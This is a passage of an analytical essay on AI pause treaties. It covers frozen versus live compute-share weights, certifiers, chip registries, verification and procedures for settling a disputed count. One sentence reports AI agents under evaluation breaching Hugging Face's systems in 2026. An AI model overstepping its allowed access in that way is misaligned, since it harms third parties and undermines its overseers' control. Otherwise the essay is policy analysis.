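If A and D ratify instead, their frozen count stays at 70%, so the pause cannot start without B or C. But D is growing fast, and the live count for A and D reaches 75% after 19 months and 76.9% after two years. The frozen table then delays a pause that already has the coverage its drafters wanted.

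Fast growth alone does not cause the error. If all four countries doubled their compute every six months, the shares would never change. What matters is how much faster outsiders grow than members. Write m for the frozen count as a fraction, and r for the outsiders' growth factor divided by the members'. Then

live count = 100 × m ÷ (m + (1 − m) × r).

In the example, C and D together grow from 20 to 108.3, a factor of 5.41, while A and B grow by a factor of 2.83. So r is 1.91, and the formula again gives 67.6%.

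The same formula gives the amount of drift that would bring real coverage below the threshold. With 80% signed up and a threshold of 75%, this happens once outsiders' compute has grown by more than a third relative to members'. If C also ratified, the frozen count would be 90%, and D's compute would have to triple relative to members', which takes 19 months at these rates.

### How fast real shares move

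Emission shares change slowly compared with the compute shares in this invented case, where A and B lose more than 12 points in 18 months. China's 2005 share in the Paris table is only about seven points below the estimate for 2014, nine years later.

Real compute shares have not moved quite that fast, but they have moved much faster than shares of emissions. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) increased their combined share of the world's AI compute from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Power stations and steelworks last for decades, so a country's past emissions are a good guide to its present ones. But if the stock of AI compute grows 2.5-fold a year, about 84% of it is less than two years old.

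National shares are currently drifting towards the United States, which took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to 何. If it kept doing so while the world's stock doubled every nine months, the stock would quadruple in 18 months, and three-quarters of it would be new. The American share would then be

(72 + 3 × 78) ÷ 4 = 76.5%.

A table frozen now would therefore probably understate the coverage of a pause that the United States had joined. That error is safer than overstating coverage, because it delays a pause instead of starting one with too many chips outside it. But the direction of the error depends on American companies continuing to outbuild everyone else, and the treaty would need to work even if they did not.

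### Arguments for freezing

With a frozen table, every government can see from the first day which ratifications would be enough, as governments could with Kyoto's. In the four-country case, A and B can see that the two of them suffice. The drawback is that A can also see that nothing will happen without it, and can ask for concessions. A live count would not prevent this, because A would still have half the world's compute after 18 months and would know that the others needed it. Uncertainty about the weights would weaken only a state close to the veto line, such as China at a threshold of 90%.

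Freezing the shares also prevents later reporting from changing the count. A government that regretted ratifying could not delay the pause by hiding its chips, and an outsider could not delay it by announcing data centres that it had not finished. But honest corrections would have no effect either. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* relies on a mismatch between customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If negotiators based the table on the Malaysian figures and discovered the discrepancy a year later, a strict freeze would prevent them from correcting the mistake.

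The treaty could allow for this by separating corrections from updates. For, say, six months after signing, any state could submit evidence about the chips that existed on the cut-off date, and the table would change if the evidence held up. Chips bought after that date would never count. Governments could still dispute the table, but only during those six months.

A third advantage is that the question before each legislature would stay the same. Suppose B's parliament begins its debate soon after signing and votes to join ten months later, after A has joined. Under the frozen table, its vote starts the pause, as the government said it would. Under the live count, the total would be only 74.2%, and the pause would not start until another country joined. Supporters of a live count can reply that this difference should matter to B's legislators, because they would be stopping their own companies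 while more than a quarter of the world's compute remained outside the pause and was growing quickly. Publishing the live figure next to the frozen one, without giving it legal effect, would at least let legislators see how much of the world's compute the pause would cover.

### Arguments against freezing

The most serious objection is that the weights become outdated, as the 67.6% figure shows. The table could expire after nine months. If the pause had not started by then, the parties would need a new table before any further ratification could trigger it. Alternatively, the threshold could rise as the table ages. In the example, A and B would have needed a frozen count of about 85% after 18 months for their real coverage to be 75%. But raising the threshold would also create more vetoes.

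A live count would also go out of date, though later, because it measures coverage on the day the pause begins and compute keeps growing after that. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower that starts six months behind. Both obey the pause but keep adding chips, and compute doubles every six months. If the follower secretly resumed research at the start, it would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. After two years of pause, it would need only 5.7 months, even though neither side had improved its models. Gan's numbers are scenario assumptions, not forecasts, but the mechanism doesn't depend on them. An accurate count on the first day is less useful than it seems if the treaty lets chip stocks grow freely afterwards.

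Freezing the shares also shifts the argument to the choice of signing date. Governments that know the cut-off in advance can bring deliveries forward to increase their weight, or leave chips in a warehouse abroad to reduce it. Choosing 30 September over 30 June could shift several countries' shares, and each would know which date it preferred. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Those third-quarter shipments roughly equal China's entire stock at the end of 2025.

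Negotiators can prevent most of this by choosing a past date, ideally one before anyone proposed a compute threshold. Backdating has a bigger drawback for AI chips than it had for Kyoto's emissions. If the world's stock of compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a cut-off one year before signing leaves out 60% of what exists at signing.

A country with no large data centres at signing has a weight of zero, even if it later becomes a refuge for developers who want to keep training. The treaty could add such a country to the table once its compute passed a set level. Suppose a newcomer, E, builds 20 units of compute while the world's stock doubles. Adding all 20 to a table that totals 100 would overstate E's share, because the other countries' figures date from signing. Halving E's figure to account for the doubling gives it 10 units. A and B would then have 80 out of 110, or 72.7%, and the pause could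 no longer start with just the two of them.

This rule needs an estimate of the growth in world compute, which is part of what freezing the shares was supposed to avoid. But the estimate could be rough, and it would be needed only when a newcomer crossed the threshold. Minimum membership rules, like Kyoto's requirement of 55 states, are no substitute, because they count every newcomer equally, whether it has one data centre or fifty.

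Each of these repairs has drawbacks, and together they make the fixed table more like one that is continually updated. If the table expires after nine months and can be corrected during the first six, it is settled for only three. Drafters would have to choose between early expiry and a long correction period. Early expiry is probably more important, because the gap between the table and actual compute shares grows every month, while careful work before signing can at least reduce errors in the original table.

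### What the annex must define

An annex would have to list the percentages and state what they measure. The choices below can change a country's weight more than a year of new construction can.

#### Whose chips they are

For the United States, it makes little difference whether the table counts chips by location or by owner. The five American companies own 71% of the world's compute, including whatever they keep abroad, and the country hosts 72% of the compute added since 2022. The choice matters more for smaller countries. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) counts the positions that countries occupy in the AI supply chain, from materials to finished models. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions, but only one is on Swiss territory. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with one position held by its companies and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov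 add that neither a company's headquarters nor the location of its activity is enough to show that the government has control.

Location is the easiest basis to check, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that it is weak evidence of who is using the chips, because customers can reach many of the systems remotely through cloud services. Ownership is no better a guide to use. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute from cloud companies, while Google rents out much of its own to other firms.

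The annex must also specify whether all AI chips count or only those that developers use for frontier models. Epoch AI finds that a lot of the world's AI compute does not go to the leading laboratories. Leaving those chips out would make the table a closer measure of the activity that a pause is meant to stop. But an owner could reassign them to training after the count, so including them is safer.

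#### The unit

Counting chips instead of computing power would raise China's share from about 10% to about 18%. H100-equivalents avoid this once the annex fixes the number format, but they ignore memory and the connections between chips, which affect how well a chip runs a finished model. Using an index that includes both, Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold, compared with only 2.6-fold for computing capacity measured by arithmetic speed. A country that had bought mostly new chips would have a larger share on such an index than it would have in H100-equivalents.

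Arithmetic speed is the more natural choice for a pause on training, and it is easier to look up. The annex should list a conversion factor for every chip model on the market at the cut-off date, so nobody has to work one out later. It would then need a default rule only for models the drafters missed.

#### The cut-off date

A single date is not precise enough, because a chip can be sold, delivered and switched on in three different quarters. Epoch AI tracks deliveries and notes that chips may take more time to come online. If delivered compute grows 2.5-fold a year and chips start running three months after delivery, about a fifth of that compute is not yet running. Shares would be unaffected if every country had the same delay. But a country short of electricity might have far more chips in storage than its rivals, and a table based on deliveries would give it more weight.

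Deliveries leave better records than installations do, and a stored chip can be running within months. Both are reasons to count every chip delivered by the cut-off, even if it has not been installed.

#### The source of the figures

The Malaysian case shows why "customs data" would be too vague. The annex would have to specify whether the importer's or the exporter's record prevails, and which edition of any private dataset applies, because research groups revise their estimates. Private data would also have gaps. Epoch AI's chip sales figures cover Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which account for most but not all of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes a separate survey that had located an estimated 44% of global compute at 86 sites by September 2026.

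Governments could instead declare their own compute. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing capacity to enter an agreement this way, with detection used to look for whatever remains hidden. Declarations would be more complete than outside estimates if countries were honest, and worse if they weren't, so the annex could use the declared figure unless it was more than, say, 10% below a named outside estimate. Location verification, which lets regulators check where a chip is, might eventually provide a third source. According to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (CSET and Tavenner, 2026), American policymakers increasingly see it as a way to detect smuggling.

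#### Undeclared and military chips

If the table counts chips by location, smuggled chips in China count toward China's weight. China might still not want to declare them, since American officials would learn from the declaration which smuggling routes their export controls had missed. If China left out a third of its compute and nobody corrected the figure, its share would fall from 10% to 6.9%, and the threshold needed to give it a veto would rise from 90% to about 93%.

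Chips that nobody can assign to a country are a bigger problem. Take the 3.36 million chips in the residual group described by Koopmanschap and Barten, and suppose for simplicity that none had a known location. If the ratifying states had 13 million chips, leaving the unassigned ones out of the world total would give

13 ÷ 16.8 = 77%,

while including them would give

13 ÷ 20.2 = 64%.

With a 75% threshold, the pause would start under one rule but not the other. Including unlocated chips in the total without crediting them to any state is the cautious choice, because it treats them all as outside the agreement. It also gives governments that want the pause to start a reason to declare their chips before the cut-off.

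Military chips need their own rule because governments will not want to reveal where those chips are. The annex could leave them out, but that would lower the weight of the states with the most military chips. Any government could also then reduce its share by transferring a data centre to its defence ministry. A better rule would have each state declare one national total that includes its military chips, without listing the sites. Rivals would have to accept part of that total on trust or compare it with chip sales and electricity use. If they refused, the annex could print a negotiated allowance for each military power. The allowance would be a political figure rather than a measurement, but nobody could reopen it during the count once the parties had signed it.

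## Who could declare an AI pause threshold met, and how a disputed count could be settled

Who could declare the threshold met depends largely on whether the compute weights are fixed or live. Once the parties have signed a table of fixed weights, checking the threshold takes only addition, so anyone who receives the ratifications can announce the result. With live weights, someone must first find out how many chips every country has that month, including chips whose owners want to hide them.

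| | Legal mandate | Access to evidence | Speed | Independence | Acceptance by the US and China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depositary | long established for counting ratifications, none for measuring chips | whatever states send | days | high | likely with a frozen table |
| Scientific panel | reviews research, cannot bind states | published research | months | disputed | China in favour, US opposed |
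| New agency with a compute registry | whatever the treaty grants | declarations, shipping records, inspections | weeks, once it exists | depends on staff and funding | uncertain |
| Joint declaration by the leading states | their own agreement | their own records and intelligence | a day, or never | none | certain, if they make one |

### A depositary

If the treaty fixed each state's compute weight in a table, a depositary such as the UN Secretary-General would have little to decide and could announce the result on the day the ratification that met the threshold arrived, as happened with the Paris Agreement. The treaty would still need clear rules on how to count territories, regional organisations and states that withdraw, or the Secretary-General would have to refer those questions to the governments.

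The United States is less certain to accept a UN depositary for a pause agreement than for an ordinary treaty. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that when the General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, an American delegate objected that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". That objection concerns UN influence over policy, and a depositary who only adds up agreed percentages has no such influence. If the United States still refused, it could share the role with China, because Article 76 of the Vienna Convention allows one or more states to act as depositary. Either country could then delay the announcement by disputing a document.

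With live weights, the Secretary-General would have to wait for someone else's figures, as happened with the tonnage for the UN's shipping organisation. If an agency instead updated the weights every three months, governments would argue about measurements four times a year rather than at every ratification, and the official announcing the result would stay out of the argument.

### Scientific bodies

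The UN already has a scientific body for AI, but its mandate excludes most of what a certifier would do. The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (26 August 2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They synthesise existing research in one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, plus thematic briefs, and may not deal with military AI. The panel therefore has no authority to demand data from governments, count military chips or declare that a state must stop training. *AI explained*, from the UN's information centre for western Europe (UNRIC), describes the panel's role as scientific rather than regulatory.

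The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has worked quickly. It first met in March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. On 21 September it published a brief about an incident that summer, in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's announcement of the brief, says that the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings.

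But the panel can only summarise measurements that others have already made. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the panel's July report attributes about 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers to the United States and about 15% to China. Those shares match Epoch AI's estimate for May 2025, so the panel probably reused a figure more than a year old.

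Its independence is also in dispute. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a UN press release, Ukraine had earlier objected to Russia's nominee, citing close links to Russian institutions. The founding resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest but also encourages companies and foundations to support the panel with voluntary contributions. A certifier should probably have fixed funding from states, because any company that must halt a training run will look into who paid for the finding.

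The General Assembly appointed the members of the UN's AI panel by 117 votes to two, with China in favour and the United States against. The panel's co-chairs have declined to recommend policies because they say this would politicise its work. Ruling that governments must stop training would be far more political than a recommendation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* warns that such bodies lose authority when they fail to balance political legitimacy with scientific credibility.

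The International AI Safety Report is even less suitable. Governments launched it after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February 2026 with guidance from more than 100 experts. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The published list includes China but not the United States. The report makes no policy recommendations and, according to its disclaimer, does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. Its chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also co-chairs the UN panel, so a government that distrusted him could object to both.

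Before the count begins, members of either body could still propose conversion factors for different chips or a standard way to calculate the margin of error. They could also nominate reviewers for disputed figures.

### What a compute registry could establish

A chip registry would give a certifier its own evidence. It would have to cover both chips already installed and those not yet made.

Existing chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that public information links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns the chips is not enough to locate them, and small sites are hard to find. In one test, software that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts, enough to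 power about 10,000 H100s, but missed all the smaller ones in the sample.

Inspectors could visit the large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate, probably an undercount, that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres of all kinds above 10 megawatts. Visiting 1,325 sites in a year would take about 25 inspections a week. By the same estimate, 10,000 to 30,000 data centres were above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough for 100 H100s. For sites that small, an agency would have to rely mostly on declarations.

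A registry could track each new chip from the factory to its installation. If the world's AI compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the registry would cover 60% of it after one year and 84% after two, even if no one located any older chips.

The governments that host the factories would have to cooperate, most importantly Taiwan's, because of the island's chip-packaging plants. China claims Taiwan, and Taiwan is not a UN member, so even a provision allowing it to send figures to an international agency would need careful drafting. According to Tanner and colleagues, the United States is seeking partners for its own system to certify the origin of chip shipments, starting with a pilot at Panama's ports. China would be very unlikely to accept records from an American system as proof.

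### How long a registry would take to build

Published estimates mostly concern the harder task of checking what chips are doing. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately assume difficult conditions, including rapid progress in algorithms and training runs spread over many small sites. One scheme they describe needs special hardware in data centres and a facility that both sides have checked and can use for confidential tests.

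In July 2026 a research group called the AI Futures Project published Plan A, under which the United States and China would jointly regulate frontier AI. According to a summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the two countries would track 98.5% of chips, and the verification technology would take one to two years to develop.

Engineers are already testing some of this technology. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes the firm's own pilot on a rack of Nvidia chips. The pilot repeats computations to check that the chips did what their operator declared. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification equipment and publishes its results, including the failures.

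To count chips, a certifier would need declarations, shipping records and inspectors but not such equipment, so a rough registry could probably be working within a year or two of a decision to build one. The legal work might take longer than the technical work, because American data centres are private property and Congress would probably have to act before foreign inspectors could enter them. A pause that waited two years for a registry would start from more than six times as much compute as one that began at once with a frozen table.

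### Whom governments would still have to trust

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a critique of Plan A, Friedman argues that verification still requires trust, although supporters sometimes call it trustless, meaning that rivals need not believe each other. Governments would have to trust the initial declarations of compute, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, the rules for classifying chips and the bodies that settle disputes. Each would also have to trust the others not to use inspections for spying. Friedman adds that the AI Futures Project's own assessment lists core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring as not started or behind schedule. The project also estimates a chance of about 48% that its agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

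Scher and colleagues, who also assume that the parties do not trust one another, offer a partial reply. Their agreement supports separate American and Chinese verification efforts, so neither government has to depend on the other's declarations or on a neutral inspector. This reply is stronger for counting chips than for checking whether training has stopped. Harack and colleagues think that satellites and intelligence can reveal the broad shape of another state's investment in computing and power, but not what its chips are computing. The largest data centres contribute most to a count and are also the easiest to see from outside.

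But most countries have no intelligence service capable of this work and would have to rely on American or Chinese figures. The two powers could also disagree after honest counts. If the American total is 76% and the Chinese total is 73%, each government will believe its own figure, and the treaty will need a rule on whether the pause has begun. Friedman is therefore right that the parties would have to trust a body that settles disputes. They could limit the risk of trusting it by giving it few questions to decide and short deadlines.

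### A joint declaration by the leading states

The United States and China could declare the threshold met themselves, without a neutral certifier, much as they would control decisions in the council that Scher and colleagues propose. They have the best intelligence and could act within a day, and it would be awkward for either to reject a finding it had signed.

However, a joint declaration would give each power another veto. China's weight is too small to block a 75% threshold, but China could block a declaration that needed its signature. Naming China in the activation condition would also give it a veto, but only until it ratified. With a joint declaration, either power could ratify, let other states commit themselves, and then withhold its signature for as long as it wanted to keep training.

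The two governments are not working together on AI governance. Tanner and colleagues say each spent the summer of 2026 building its own group of countries. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization, and the American supply-chain initiative Pax Silica reached 24 signatories. A treaty could give both powers a role but no veto by allowing them 14 days to issue a joint declaration, after which the agency's count would take effect even without one.

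### A possible dispute procedure

The procedure below is illustrative, and its deadlines are invented. It assumes live weights, an agency that measures compute, and a treaty that gives the procedure legal effect before the pause begins, as the Vienna Convention permits.

| Day | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | The agency publishes a draft count with its margin of error |
| 1 to 10 | States that have ratified may object |
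| 11 to 31 | Technical reviewers examine the disputed figures and publish a corrected total |
| 32 to 42 | A five-member tribunal decides by majority |
| End of day 42 | If the tribunal has not decided, the reviewers' total stands |

The draft count would refer to a single date, and later construction would not be grounds for reopening it. Otherwise, data centres that outsiders opened during the six weeks could push a count that had narrowly met the threshold back below it before the tribunal ruled, and the dispute could start again.

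Objectors would have to identify the figure they challenged, give evidence, and allege an error large enough to change the result. States outside the agreement could submit evidence but not object, since the pause would not bind them and some would want to delay it. The agency would publish national totals, and only the reviewers would see data on individual sites. That division fits the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), which calls for methods of verifying claims to be trusted and visible but also confidential.

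The reviewers would deal with measurements and the tribunal with legal questions, such as whether a state that has announced its withdrawal still counts. The disputes over sanctions on Iran were mostly legal. The tribunal could have one American member, one Chinese member and three others accepted by both governments. The governments would have to agree on those three at signing, because they would be unlikely to agree on anyone once a dispute had begun. Both would probably resist the idea, because neither could block a decision alone.

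The treaty must also specify whether training can continue during the six weeks. If it can, objecting would be worthwhile just to gain more training time. A cluster of 100,000 H100s working at 40% of its peak speed performs 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days, a hundred times the limit on new training runs in the two detailed drafts.

One option is to let developers continue at their own risk and make them delete any model they trained after day 0 if the tribunal upholds the count. Nobody would have to stop because of a mistaken draft, but no inspector can prove that a company has kept no copy. A temporary halt from day 0 is easier to check. It also disrupts developers less than it might seem, because they can save an unfinished run to resume later and use the chips to serve customers in the meantime. Governments that ratified on the promise that they would not have to stop alone would be agreeing to stop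 for up to six weeks because of a draft, though they would know that, by the agency's best estimate, the threshold had been met.

### A count of 76% with a three-point error

Suppose the draft count is 76%, the threshold is 75%, and the margin of error is three points either way. True coverage then lies between 73% and 79%. If every value in that range is equally likely, the chance that the members have really reached the threshold is

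(79 − 75) ÷ (79 − 73) = 67%.

If values near 76% are likelier than the extremes, and the range is a conventional 95% interval, the chance is about 74%. Whether the pause starts depends on how the treaty treats the margin:

| Rule | Count needed | Result at 76% | Weight needed for a veto |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The best estimate must reach 75% | 75% | the pause starts | more than 25% |
| The whole range must reach 75% | 78% | it does not start | more than 22% |
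| Some part of the range must reach 75% | 72% | the pause starts | more than 28% |

Requiring the whole range to reach 75% effectively raises the threshold. If the margin grew to five points, the count would have to reach 80%. The requirement also rewards states that withhold data, because poorer data widen the margin. The drafters could remove that incentive by fixing the margin in the treaty.

A margin of three points would be an improvement on what is possible today. Suppose investigators have located 19.2 million of the world's 20.2 million chips, and the ratifying states hold 76% of those. If the missing million are all outside the agreement, true coverage is 72.2%. If they all belong to members, it is 77.2%. Even Plan A's tracking target would not quite settle this case. With 98.5% of chips tracked and members holding 76% of those, coverage could be as low as

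0.76 × 98.5 = 74.9%.

A second count three months later would reduce random errors, such as mistakes in individual companies' reports. It would do little about a hidden data centre, which both counts would miss.

### Declaring too early and declaring too late

The choice of rule depends on which mistake is worse. Let p be the chance that the members have met the threshold, E the cost of starting when they have not, and L the cost of failing to start when they have. Starting is the better choice when

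(1 − p) × E < p × L.

With p at two-thirds, this means starting unless a premature pause would be more than twice as costly as a late one.

A pause declared prematurely might leave 26% of compute outside it instead of 25%. The extra point matters little in itself, but a government that wanted to keep training could say it was not bound, and others could stop complying in response, which is the greater danger. A rule like Pillar One's, with a lower threshold for ending a pause than for starting one, would reduce this danger because a corrected count of 74% would not by itself end the pause.

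The harm from starting too early also depends on which countries have joined the pause. If China had not joined, a mistaken six-week halt would erase almost a quarter of the six-month lead that Scher and colleagues estimate American companies have. If both countries had joined, neither would lose ground to the other.

When a pause starts late, developers use the extra time to finish training runs. Under both detailed drafts, they could keep the resulting models, and no later ruling could remove what their researchers had learned. Someone who doubts that these models are dangerous will see little harm in that. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar dilemma for AI policy in general: acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

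Governments that have ratified a pause have presumably decided that continued training is the greater risk. The best estimate is a reasonable standard for them when both the United States and China have joined. If China were still outside, they would have more to lose from a mistake, so the treaty could require 78%.
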